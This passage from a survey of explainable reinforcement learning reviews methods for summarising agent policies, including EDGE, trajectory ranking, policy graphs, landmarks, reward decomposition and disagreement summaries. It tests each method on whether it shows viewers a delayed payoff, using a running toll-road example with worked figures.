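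Their next study, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), adjusted the teaching to each person. It divided the reward function into small lessons, such as a lower and then an upper limit on the penalty for mud. After each lesson, participants predicted a route. If they were wrong, they saw the correct route and another example aimed at their mistake, then took further tests until they succeeded. The system chose what to show next using a model of the person's beliefs, which it updated after every example and answer.

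The study recruited 206 people. Those taught in this way lost an average of 0.24 points per prediction compared with the best route, 43% less than the 0.42 lost by those who saw a fixed series of examples. Both groups had the same median number of examples and tests. People who received tests and corrections but no extra teaching lost 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either group. The groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, despite the difference in their predictions.

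One of the two tasks contains a delayed payoff. The robot may go out of its way to collect a skateboard, which reduces the penalty for each later move. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far away the skateboard is and how far the robot has left to ride. Participants therefore had to predict when the robot would accept an early loss for a later gain. They found this task harder than the mud task. Their average loss was 0.45, compared with 0.18, although Lee and colleagues had designed the skateboard task to be more difficult and the losses may not be directly comparable. The advantage of adaptive teaching came mainly from the skateboard task, where it reduced the average loss from 0.62 to 0.33.

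This is some of the best evidence that people can learn to predict a delayed-payoff strategy from examples. But the participants did not learn from a passive summary. They also knew which features affected the reward, and all the robots they saw planned equally far ahead.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used a similar skateboard task and a taxi task. Some of the 39 participants saw a robot take a wrong route based on a common misconception and had to explain and correct it. Others only explained their own predictions, and a control group gave no explanations. The group that corrected errors did not do significantly better on tests given immediately afterwards or a day later. Both groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the two tests while the control group got worse, but these differences were not significant. With so few people,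 the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Of the 25 people who had to give explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and trade-offs, and only two mainly copied what they had seen. This is almost the opposite of the HIV result. One likely reason is that viewers can see the drawbacks of a route across a grid, such as extra steps, but can infer little about the agent's objective from a row of unfamiliar blood measurements.

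### What the viewer has to know already

The two-road calculation works only because the viewer knows almost everything except the discount factor. Lee and colleagues' 2022 study instead assumes that viewers know the discount factor and everything else about the environment except the reward weights. Huang and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, and the programs that reconstructed policies from summaries also used fixed values for it. These studies therefore leave open whether examples can teach people how patient an agent is.

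Two roads are not enough when the viewer is unsure of both the agent's rewards and its patience. An agent with γ = 0.99 that values every prize 40% less than the viewer assumes will also enter for a prize of 40 and refuse for 38. The road with 5 tolls and a prize of 9 separates the two agents, because the one with γ = 0.95 enters and the other takes the point. Adding a road of a different length therefore helps more than adding another prize between 38 and 40.

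Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe each trajectory by its discounted total of each reward feature, and consider all the differences between trajectories that an environment allows. Suppose a second environment allows a difference that can't be produced by combining differences from the first. Then some wrong reward function will fit all possible feedback from the first environment but fail in the second. For example, a toll road without exits allows only two trajectories, so even unlimited feedback reveals only which one the agent prefers.

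The algorithm first picks environments that together reveal as much as possible about the reward, then picks examples within them. In two sets of 50 simulated grids, with ten held back for testing, rewards learned from these examples led to almost no loss in the unseen grids. Examples spread at random over the available environments did worse. The learners were programs with a fixed discount factor, so the result is about the information in the examples and doesn't show what people would learn from them.

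People may also consider features that the method ignores. In the grid study, participants knew that only tile colours mattered to the agent, but some still thought it was heading for the centre of the screen. A viewer of the toll road examples might think that the agent prefers scenic roads. If the road with a prize of 40 were more scenic than the one with 38, the two examples would support this mistake. To avoid this, the maker would have to keep everything except the prize the same.

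Mistakes by the agent cause a different problem. If the agent enters by accident when the prize is 38, an exact viewer will permanently rule out γ = 0.95, but a viewer who tolerates small losses will keep it because the mistake reduces the return by only 0.21. Huang and colleagues point out that one of their approximate viewers has the same mathematical form as a standard model of an agent that makes random errors, so allowing for imprecise viewers can also allow for the agent's mistakes.

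If an agent makes systematic mistakes, the viewer again faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what the agent wants from how well it plans. An agent with γ = 0.99 that always expects prizes to be 40% smaller than they are would make the same choices on any road as one that values them 40% less.

The maker of the summary also has to know the true objective to choose examples that teach it. For an artificial agent, this is usually the reward function used in training, but the trained agent may not pursue it well in every situation. If the maker calculates ideal trajectories from that function instead of recording the agent's behaviour, viewers may learn the intended objective correctly and still mispredict what the agent does.

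## Do summaries built from whole trajectories or subgoals keep the plan together?

Examples chosen to teach an objective leave viewers to work out the plan themselves. Other methods present the early loss and the later gain together. Some score time steps or whole trajectories by how the run ends, while others compress the behaviour into stages and show their order. Most of these methods do not have to fit the plan into a clip of fixed length. The toll-road figures below are again calculated from the published rules, with γ = 0.95 unless stated otherwise.

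### Scoring steps by the final reward

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, look for the time steps that contribute most to an agent's final reward. They need only the states, actions and rewards from many episodes (complete runs), and no access to the agent's policy or Q-values. They train a separate model to predict how each episode ends, then read the importance of each step from that model:

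1. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step, turns each step into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller network turns the last of these into an embedding of the whole episode.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated outputs, assigns each step t a value fₜ. It adds two components. One compares individual steps, within an episode and across episodes. The other compares whole episodes, so that steps from similar episodes receive related values.
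3. A linear formula predicts the final reward: y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise. For outcomes such as a win or a loss, a similar formula gives the probability of each.
4. The weights w₁ to w_T are the importance scores of the steps.

EDGE assigns each time step one weight, which applies to every episode. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate most strongly with the highly weighted ones. EDGE comes closest to linking a loss to a gain here, but the correlation measures how similar two steps are. Toll booths resemble each other far more than the entrance resembles the prize, so the method would tend to group the booths together unless the network had learned to represent the entrance and the prize similarly.

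The prediction target, y, also doesn't show the loss. If a game gives rewards along the way, y is their total, which is 30 for a full trip down the toll road and also 30 for a free road with a prize of 30.

### Testing the importance scores

Guo and colleagues check whether the highlighted steps matter by interfering with them. They take the highest-scoring steps of an episode and keep the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the recorded actions up to that run, substitute random actions during it, and let the agent finish the game. If the run is l steps long in an episode of T steps, and the final reward changes by d, the score is

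log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max)

where d_max is the largest possible change. A lower score is better, because it means that a short disruption had a large effect.

EDGE scored best in all three main test games: a runner trying to get past a blocker, a kicker against a defender, and Pong. The researchers also attacked each agent by forcing random actions at the 30 steps that EDGE most often rated as important in winning games. In Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by other methods. In the other two games, EDGE was only one or two points ahead of the next best method.

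This is good evidence that the highlighted steps influence the result, but the test does not measure the connection between distant steps. If the entrance and the prize both scored highly, the test would keep only one of them, because they are not adjacent. Guo and colleagues suggest extending the test to several separate runs of steps. On the toll road with exits, the test would also favour the end of the plan. Leaving at the entrance changes the total by 29, from 30 to 1. Leaving after ten tolls changes it by 40, and abandoning the prize changes it by 50.

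One of their Pong examples shows a similar difficulty. In a game the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent was out of position. The movements that put it out of position came earlier, and a viewer would need to see them to understand what went wrong.

### When a good predictor is not a cause

A step can help predict the final reward without affecting it. Suppose the toll road has no exits and the prize is 50 on half the trips and 100 on the others. A sign at the tenth booth shows which prize lies ahead. The agent enters every time, so the total is either 30 or 80.

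A model can predict the total perfectly from the tenth booth or any later step, because the recurrent network retains the information from the sign. The entrance is useless for prediction because the agent does the same thing there on every trip. But entering is the only decision the agent makes, and it could not get the prize otherwise. Recordings from training would help if they included trips on which the agent took the point, because the choice at the entrance would then vary along with the total.

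The random-action test would reveal this mistake, because the agent has only one available action at the tenth booth and randomizing it changes nothing. Viewers who saw only the importance scores would not have this check. Milani and colleagues warn more generally that users should not infer causation from an explanation that provides only correlations.

Researchers who train language-model agents have the same problem when they decide which actions to reward. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) points out that crediting actions by the final outcome favours those that merely appear in successful trajectories. *CARL* (2025) instead defines a state's criticality as how much the choice of action there affects the final outcome. By that definition, the entrance to the road without exits is critical and the booth with the sign is not.

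### Ranking whole trajectories

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank complete trajectories instead of picking out steps. They start from I(s), the difference in Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses, and multiply it by a second term:

I(s, a) = I(s) × g(s, a)

They tried five versions of g and preferred one that represents closeness to the goal. It divides the expected return V(s) by the value of the final state:

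g(s) = |V(s) / V(s_final)|

A trajectory's importance is the average of I(s, a) over all its steps. The researchers take the highest-ranked trajectories and select the one with the best outcome, such as the highest reward or the shortest length.

The tests used Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line, and LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land. The trajectories came from throughout training, so they included good and bad attempts. The table shows averages for the five highest-ranked trajectories.

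| Second term | Acrobot reward | Acrobot steps | LunarLander reward | LunarLander steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Q-value difference only) | −69.0 | 70.0 | 116.87 | 1,000 |
| Chosen action compared with the average action | −69.0 | 70.0 | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| Error in the agent's Q-value estimate | −69.8 | 70.8 | 117.37 | 1,000 |
| Certainty of the policy | −72.2 | 73.2 | 121.27 | 871.0 |
| Value scaled between its minimum and maximum | −69.0 | 70.0 | 120.59 | 1,000 |
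| Value relative to the final state | −67.8 | 68.8 | 207.13 | 319.2 |

The goal term made little difference in Acrobot and a large one in LunarLander, where the simple Q-value difference favoured attempts that ran until the 1,000-step limit. But this is a weak test of an explanation method, because sorting the trajectories by total reward would by definition have produced the highest average reward, without any importance formula. Clifford F and colleagues did not test whether people understood the agents better. They also acknowledge that the ranking is less informative when all the trajectories come from a fully trained agent, because most are then nearly equal in quality.

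If the final state in the toll road with exits is given a value of 50, the value just before the prize, a full trip has an average importance of 15.1, compared with 0.4 for taking the point. The method would therefore select the full trip, and viewers would see the decision, the tolls and the prize in order, even on a much longer road. Sequeira and Gervasio's long sequences have the same advantage.

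The ranking can still misrepresent the agent. The decision to enter accounts for only about 0.1% of the trip's total importance, because the expected return is low at the entrance, which makes both parts of the formula small. Almost all the importance comes from states near the prize, and the formula doesn't subtract the tolls the agent paid to get there.

For example, an agent with γ = 0.90 takes the point once trained, but it may have made the full trip while exploring. That trip scores 9.6 and taking the point scores 0.04, so the method would present the trip as the agent's most important behaviour, even though the trained agent would never choose it.

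The formula for closeness also gives odd results when rewards are negative. In Acrobot, each step earns a reward of −1, so without discounting, a state 60 steps from the end has a value of about −60 and a state near the end about −1. Applied as written, the formula gives the largest ratio when the arm is furthest from success.

Measuring physical distance to the goal would cause a different problem, because delayed-payoff strategies often involve detours. *How You Move Tells What You'll Do* (2026) found that only three of 2,000 eight-step sequences of people's recorded activities moved steadily closer to a goal, as measured in a video model's internal representation. Expected return handles detours better because it can rise even when a step leads away from the goal.

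### Forcing the agent off its path

After selecting a trajectory, Clifford F and colleagues test it against alternatives. At each state, they make the agent choose a different action from the one it took, then let it follow its policy to the end. Every alternative to the trajectory chosen with the goal term took longer in Acrobot and earned less in LunarLander. Some alternatives to the trajectory chosen without the goal term were better than it.

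On the toll road, this comparison would show viewers much of the missing connection between the tolls and the prize. The agent scores 1 point if it avoids the first toll, −1 if it leaves after one toll, −10 if it leaves after ten, and −20 if it refuses the prize. The original trip scores 30, so viewers can see that the agent had to keep paying tolls to get the higher score.

The comparison changes only one action at a time, so it may miss a route to the prize that avoids the losses but requires two unusual choices in a row. It would also support the wrong conclusion about the agent with γ = 0.90 if it used undiscounted totals, since the full trip totals 30 and the point is worth only 1. With discounting, the full trip has a return of −2.71, and viewers could see that the agent prefers the point.

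### The toll road as a diagram of stages

A diagram can show the same plan without making viewers watch 20 nearly identical payments. The first diagram below shows only the stages and the actions that connect them. The second adds the rewards and the option the agent declines.

```
Stages only

  entrance --enter--> 19 booths --pay--> prize --collect--> end

Stages with rewards

  entrance --enter: -1--> 19 booths --pay: -1 each--> prize --collect: +50--> end
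     |
     +--take the point: +1 (declined)--> end
```

The first version preserves the order of events however long the road is, but it shows the loss at each booth only if someone writes the rewards on the arrows. Without the rewards, it would look the same if the booths were free or if the agent received a point at each one.

The second version shows the total loss of 20, the gain of 50, and what the agent gave up at the entrance. Viewers would still need the discount factor to understand why a less patient agent takes the point.

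### Abstract policy graphs

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) produce such diagrams automatically. Their abstract policy graph groups states that the agent treats similarly and labels each arrow with an action and a probability.

The algorithm needs a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the expected return V(s) under that policy, and a set of recorded transitions. It describes each state by yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent has a key. It first discards transitions in which the recorded action differs from the one the policy would now take, then groups the remaining states by action. Within each group, it calculates how much every feature matters:

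importance = (average V where the feature is absent − average V where it is present) × √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ is the share of states without the feature, and p₁ is the share with it. The algorithm splits the group whose most important feature has the largest absolute score, and repeats this until every score falls below a threshold. It then counts how often the agent moves from each group to each other group.

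Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated production task in which making one item can use up others. In one small example, the agent needs items 3 and 4 to make item 1, but making item 3 uses up item 4. The best plan is to make item 4, then 3, then 4 again, then 1. A graph can show why the agent makes item 4 twice, which might look like a mistake in a short clip.

With 15 items, the task has 32,768 possible states. Given transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, the method identified which features mattered with over 93% accuracy. In tasks with up to about a billion states, the size of the graph grew roughly in proportion to the number of items, while the number of states grew exponentially. Predictions of later actions were consistently correct when the task involved no chance and became gradually less accurate when it did.

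These tests measure size and accuracy. Topin and Veloso were still conducting a user study when they published, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that they evaluated interpretability computationally.

### What merging states removes

On the toll road with exits, the algorithm would hide the decision to enter. Suppose entering counts as the same action as paying, and two features describe the states: whether a point is available and whether the agent has already paid ten tolls. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest difference between the best and second-best Q-values, which here is 4.09, at the entrance.

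The feature for ten tolls scores 10.7, so the algorithm splits the road in half. Within the first half, the feature for the available point scores 2.3, which is below the threshold, so the entrance stays in the same group as the first nine booths.

| Stage | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance and first nine booths | pay | same stage 90%, last ten booths 10% |
| Last ten booths | pay | same stage 90%, prize 10% |
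| Prize | collect | end 100% |

The decision to enter is hidden inside a stage called "pay". The percentages are also misleading. The agent always makes ten payments in each half, but the percentages make it look as if it has a 10% chance of moving on after each one.

The finished arrows omit the rewards recorded in the original transitions. Adding those rewards would restore the tolls and the prize, but not the point the agent declined, because the algorithm discards transitions in which the agent acts differently from its current policy. The maker of the graph would have to add that option separately.

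Merging can also damage the link. For example, agents might reach a station either by paying tolls, which earns them a ticket, or by a free path, which does not. Only ticket holders receive a prize. If the graph leaves out tickets, it shows a single station with some chance of a prize, and viewers cannot tell that the tolls made the difference. If holding a ticket were included as a feature, the algorithm would probably separate the two cases, because their expected returns differ.

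*RewardFlow* (2026) also joins trajectories at shared states, to estimate rewards for individual actions, and finds that successful and failed runs can pass through the same state. When an agent cannot observe everything relevant, the method uses the agent's interaction history to decide whether two states match. In the station example, that history would show who had paid.

### Landmarks on the way to a goal

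Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *TLdR*, summarise a policy by its *policy landmarks*, the facts that become true on every route it takes to the goal. In their example, a travel assistant has a complicated plan for getting someone to a flight. In the summary, the traveller reaches the first station, the airport shuttle station, the airport and gate 10, and then boards the plane.

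The method takes a model of the environment, a starting state, a goal and a policy that lists an action for every reachable state. It converts these into a simpler planning problem with one action per reachable state. Each action can be used only when the facts of its state are true, and it adds every new fact that the policy's real action might produce. Once a fact is true, it stays true. A standard planning program then finds the facts that every solution requires, called landmarks, and the order among them. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that every landmark it finds is a real landmark of the policy, although the compact version of the method may miss some.

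In one benchmark, policies had an average of 3,973 reachable states and 6.25 landmarks, excluding facts about the start and the goal. In another, they averaged 104.8 reachable states and 8.8 landmarks.

The researchers also asked people to summarise policies for a travel task and a delivery task. Each participant chose four facts from a list of 13, five or six of which were landmarks. The 41 participants who remained after the researchers excluded those who misunderstood the policy picked landmarks for 125 of their 164 choices (76%). Random choices would have been landmarks 38 to 46% of the time. The result suggests that people find landmarks natural as subgoals, but it does not show that reading landmarks helps people understand a policy. The participants also saw no rewards, so they had no losses to explain.

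On the toll road, every booth is a landmark because the agent passes all of them on every trip, so listing the landmarks doesn't shorten the summary. Sreedharan and colleagues foresee this problem for tasks with little or no randomness, and recommend starting with *model landmarks*, the facts that every possible policy must satisfy to reach the goal. That doesn't shorten the summary here either, because only one road leads to the prize.

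Comparing the two sets of landmarks could still show whether a loss was necessary. If a free side road also led to the prize, paying a toll would be a landmark of this agent's policy but not of the task. Viewers could then see that the agent had paid when it did not have to, perhaps because it likes paying or plans badly. On the original road, the tolls are landmarks of the task too, so no agent could reach the prize without paying them. This is stronger evidence that the tolls and the prize are linked than the order of events alone, but viewers would still need to know what each toll costs.

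Landmarks are limited in what they can show about motives, because someone has to specify the prize as the goal before the program runs. An agent that likes paying and collects the prize at the end would produce the same landmarks as one that pays to get the prize. The summary would present the prize as the purpose of both trips because its maker had assumed it was.

Landmarks can also hide risk, since they describe only runs that reach the goal. If the road ended in a prize half the time and a loss the other half, the list of landmarks would still start at the entrance and end at the prize. An abstract policy graph would at least show the two probabilities.

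If the agent has several strategies, sometimes taking a northern road and sometimes a southern one, no booth appears on every route. To handle this, *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) groups trajectories into strategies and finds a separate set of landmarks for each.

### Strategic states within a fixed distance

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for intermediate goals without using rewards or Q-values. Their method, SSX, needs the policy and a way to simulate where it leads. It calculates the most likely path between every pair of states, then groups states connected by likely paths. Within each group, it selects *strategic states*, which lie on many of the paths leading out of the group and are not too close to each other.

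In a grid with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states were the doors. In another game, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open a locked door. Explanations from successive points in one run described the agent looking for the key, getting it and then using it to open the door. Viewers could see why the agent did not go straight to the door only by combining several of these explanations.

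Luss and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man with two agents. One had learned to eat all the food, and the other to eat a pill and then hunt the ghost. Participants saw either groups of game states with their strategic states or a visual version of decision rules, and said which agent the explanation described. The 37 responses came from people with technical backgrounds, and the researchers removed five as probable duplicates. People identified the agents significantly more accurately from strategic states than from decision rules (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the rule-based ones.

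This study comes closer than most to testing whether people can infer an objective from a summary. But participants knew the two possible objectives in advance and didn't need to recognise a sacrifice to tell them apart. The hunting agent received no reward for food, so it lost nothing by ignoring it.

Large games have too many states to analyse at once, so Luss and colleagues include only those within a fixed number of moves from the starting point. They used six moves for the key game and eight for Pong. With a six-move limit, an analysis starting at the toll road's entrance would include states only up to the one after six tolls. SSX could show the agent heading for that state, but not for the prize. The prize would first come within range after 14 tolls, long after the agent had decided to enter.

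Raising the limit to 20 would be easy on a single road with 21 states, but it could be impractical in a game with more choices. Luss and colleagues found that the number of states in their small Pac-Man game grew as if there were two or three options per move. At that rate, looking 20 moves ahead would involve about one million to 3.5 billion states.

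## Does showing expected rewards or alternative outcomes explain a present loss?

A summary can keep its clips short and add information about what lies beyond them by showing the rewards the agent expects or what would have happened if it had chosen differently. In the toll road example, viewers would learn about the prize from the expected rewards, and the alternative would show them the point the agent turned down.

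### Splitting expected reward by type

A Q-value is a single number, so it hides the losses and gains that went into it. *Reward decomposition* keeps them apart. The designer divides the reward into types, such as tolls and prizes, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type c. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), added over all types c

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. Viewers see the parts as a set of bars for each action.

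At the entrance to the toll road, with γ = 0.95, entering would have two bars, −12.8 for the tolls and 17.9 for the prize. Taking the point would have a single bar of 1. These bars would show that the agent expects to lose something by entering but to gain more than it loses, even if the clip beside them stopped after a few tolls.

The result depends on how the designer divides the reward into types. If one type called "money" covered both tolls and prizes, viewers would see a single bar of 5.1 and no loss. A good division can also reveal a loss that reward shaping has hidden. With the shaping reward based on V*, every step of the trip has a total reward of 0. If the agent learns the shaping terms as a separate type, the bars for entering are −12.8 for tolls, 17.9 for prizes and −5.1 for shaping. The bars for taking the point are 1 for the point and −5.1 for shaping. The shaping bar is the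 same for both actions, so viewers can ignore it when comparing them.

### What people learned from reward bars

Septon and colleagues combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS in two online experiments. In one, 127 people judged simulated drivers, and in the other, 159 people judged Ms. Pac-Man agents. Each participant saw states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, shown either as short videos or as still images with reward bars. The researchers used stills for the bars because the bars change from state to state and take time to read.

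The agents had different rewards. For example, a driver called Fast and Furious received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-most lane. For each pair of reward types, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it prioritised neither.

People who saw bars did significantly better than people who saw videos in both experiments. HIGHLIGHTS videos beat random ones only in Ms. Pac-Man, and choosing the states with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant overall difference once people had bars. It may have helped when an agent's preferences were close together, though these success rates come from small groups and have wide margins of error:

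| Summary | Fast and Furious driver | Ms. Pac-Man agent that prefers blue ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, video | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, video | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 55% | 31% |

The task favoured the bars because participants had to say which types of reward mattered to the agent, and the bars display almost exactly that. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the question too well. For Ms. Pac-Man, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values.

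Neither experiment asked people to explain a loss. The drivers lost 3 points for crashing, but the highway bars showed only the three positive rewards. The Ms. Pac-Man bars included dying, but only for the action the agent chose, so viewers could not compare that action with the alternatives.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people with no training in AI an agent making 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. For each decision, the agent had to attack one part of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. Participants predicted each attack, then saw what happened, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

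People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). In a longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) compare the groups separately and report that only people who saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than those given no explanation. Using both also took disproportionate mental effort, and in some situations people who saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than everyone else.

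Only 13 participants mentioned that the agent took the future into account, although the researchers had introduced the bars as predictions of future score. Nine of the 13 had seen bars. If about half of all participants saw bars, a split of nine to four could easily be due to chance. Other participants may also have understood that the agent considered the future without writing it down.

The highest-scoring description nevertheless explained a present loss as a way to avoid a larger one later. Its writer, who had seen both bars and maps, said that the agent attacked the largest, healthiest base to take the most damage. If the agent survived with little health, it might later have to attack its own allies and lose far more. The writer had worked this out partly from the agent's expected rewards.

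### When will the reward arrive?

A bar for each type of reward doesn't show when the reward will come. The prize's bar would be 17.9 whether the prize was 50 after 20 steps, 29.9 after ten, or 17.9 straight away. The bar for tolls could stand for 20 small tolls or one large one. Someone watching the agent lose points therefore can't tell from the bars how long the losses should continue or when to suspect that the plan has failed.

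Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the expected return by time instead. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, sets out the proof and tests the method on people. The agent replaces its single Q-value with a list:

( E[Rₜ₊₁], γE[Rₜ₊₂], …, γⁿ⁻¹E[Rₜ₊ₙ], E[γⁿRₜ₊ₙ₊₁ + γⁿ⁺¹Rₜ₊ₙ₊₂ + …] )

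The first n entries are the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each of the next n steps. The last entry is the sum of the discounted rewards it expects after that. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

A reader cannot recover the individual rewards from a Q-value, because many different lists of rewards have the same sum. In Towers's example, a drone chooses between a treasure chest worth 4 points and a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins. A reader cannot tell from these similar numbers that one route has a single large reward at the end, while the other has four small ones, three of which arrive sooner.

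The agent therefore has to learn the list. Towers gives its neural network n + 1 outputs for each action. In training, the first output moves towards the reward just received. Each of the next outputs moves towards γ times the output one place earlier in the following state's list, and the final output covers all remaining rewards. When the agent pays a toll on the toll road, a prize 20 steps away becomes 19 steps away, so it moves one place earlier in the list.

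Towers took already trained agents for three Atari games and retrained them to produce the lists. The retrained agents scored close to the originals, and training was about 10% slower than with a standard agent.

With γ = 0.95 and n = 40, an accurate agent at the entrance to the toll road would produce these values:

| Step | Enter, discounted | Enter, without discounting | Take the point |
|---|---|---|---|
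| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.95 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.63 | −1 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.38 | −1 | 0 |
| 21 | 17.92 | 50 | 0 |
| All steps | 5.09 | 30 | 1 |

Viewers would see twenty losses followed by the prize, even if the clip ended after the first toll. They need the discounted values to understand the agent's choice, because the undiscounted ones only describe the events. But they can use the undiscounted values to work out how a less patient agent would value the same trip. At γ = 0.90, the total is −2.7, less than the single point on offer.

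A list of expected rewards explains less when the plan is longer than the list. On the road with 60 tolls and a prize of 500, the same agent's list would show 40 tolls and then one combined value of 21.4 for all later steps. Viewers could tell that a gain comes after the fortieth step, but not when, or that 20 more tolls come first. Towers suggests letting each entry cover several steps, so a list of the same length covers more of the plan, but this can merge a loss with a gain. In groups of seven steps, the original trip becomes −6.0, −4.2 and 15.3, and the last number combines six tolls with the prize.

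An expected reward also hides risk. If the road is equally likely to end in a gain of 50 points or a loss of 20, the list shows 15, a result that never occurs. In Towers's Atari games, the training rewards were often either 0 or 1, so the expected reward was the probability of getting a reward of 1. When rewards vary more in size, the probability of each has to be given separately.

### Can people use the timing?

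Towers tested a version of these forecasts on 100 people. He trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. Participants saw a game state and an explanation of the agent's next decision, then picked which of the four goals the agent had. The forecast appeared as a chart with a one-sentence summary written by a language model.

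| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in similar past situations | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over time | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

With the forecast, people identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life about half the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they could recognise it without considering when rewards would arrive. The other three agents differed in the size and frequency of their positive rewards, and people identified each only about a quarter to a third of the time.

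The participants seem to have noticed whether the agent expected gains or losses, but made little use of the timing, which is the information this method adds. They also gave the forecast the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, and several wrote that it was hard to interpret. A forecast for the toll road might be easier to read, because it changes only once, from loss to gain. But the test gives little reason to assume that people would understand a chart of expected rewards without an explanation.

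### Forecasting from the outside

Both kinds of split described so far change how the agent learns. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to forecast its future rewards by type. They designed this method for computer networks, where outside conditions such as traffic strongly affect what happens next.

One agent chooses the picture quality of a streamed video. Its reward rises with quality and falls when the quality changes or the video stalls. It chose medium quality at one moment and high quality at another, although the two moments had very similar histories. CrystalBox's forecasts suggest that the agent gave up some quality in the first case because high quality would probably have led to stalling later. The forecast for the second case included no such penalty.

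To learn these forecasts, CrystalBox runs the agent in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions. It adds up the discounted rewards of each type that follow, and trains a neural network to predict these totals from the starting state and action. Some runs begin with an exploratory action, so that CrystalBox can also forecast the results of choices the agent would not normally make.

The forecasts had smaller errors on recordings held back from training than two methods that estimated the future by sampling past recordings. Patel and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts helped people. They warn that the approach relies on frequent, informative rewards and may struggle where rewards are rare, as in mazes or chess. On the toll road, tolls would be easy to forecast, but the program would need enough complete trips to learn about the prize. CrystalBox would not show when the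 prize was due, because it splits rewards only by type.

### Showing the choice that the agent rejected

An explanation of a loss also has to show what the agent could have done instead. Amitai and Amir's disagreement summaries provide an alternative by running a second agent from the same state. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Let one agent, the Leader, play the game. In every state, ask the other agent, the Disagreer, what it would do.
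2. When the two choose different actions, let the Disagreer follow its own policy for a fixed number of steps and record the result.
3. Return the simulation to the state where they disagreed and continue with the Leader.
4. After ten games, score all the disagreements and keep the five most important, leaving out those that overlap too much.
5. Swap the agents' roles and repeat.

Viewers see both agents on the screen at once, moving apart from the same position. The score compares where they end up after h steps:

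importance = |V(last state of the Leader) − V(last state of the Disagreer)|

Here V is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, after the algorithm puts the estimates on a common scale. A disagreement therefore scores highly if both agents assign a much higher value to one of the final states than to the other.

Amitai and Amir first tested disagreement summaries with 74 people, who compared pairs of Frogger agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people chose correctly significantly more often with disagreement summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. Some people who saw HIGHLIGHTS thought the best agent was "very indecisive", and Amitai and Amir suspect this was because one clip showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs.

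In the second experiment, 45 people judged which of two drivers gave more weight to a trait such as speed or distance from other cars. Disagreement summaries did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of drivers, but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show that driver only in the bottom lane. Participants had no clear preference between the methods. The experiments give stronger evidence that disagreement summaries help people identify the better player than that they help explain an agent's priorities.

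### A patient agent beside an impatient one

On the toll road without exits, an agent with γ = 0.95 and one with γ = 0.90 disagree only at the entrance, so a disagreement summary would show the point that the patient agent gave up. Viewers who know that both agents have the same rewards could also rule out that the patient agent likes tolls.

But the summary has to continue long enough to show the later gain. Amitai and Amir recorded five steps after each disagreement in Frogger and ten in the highway simulation. With either setting, viewers would see the impatient agent collect a point and the patient one only lose points, so the better long-term choice would look worse. Recording 21 steps would show the patient agent finishing with 30 points and the impatient one with 1.

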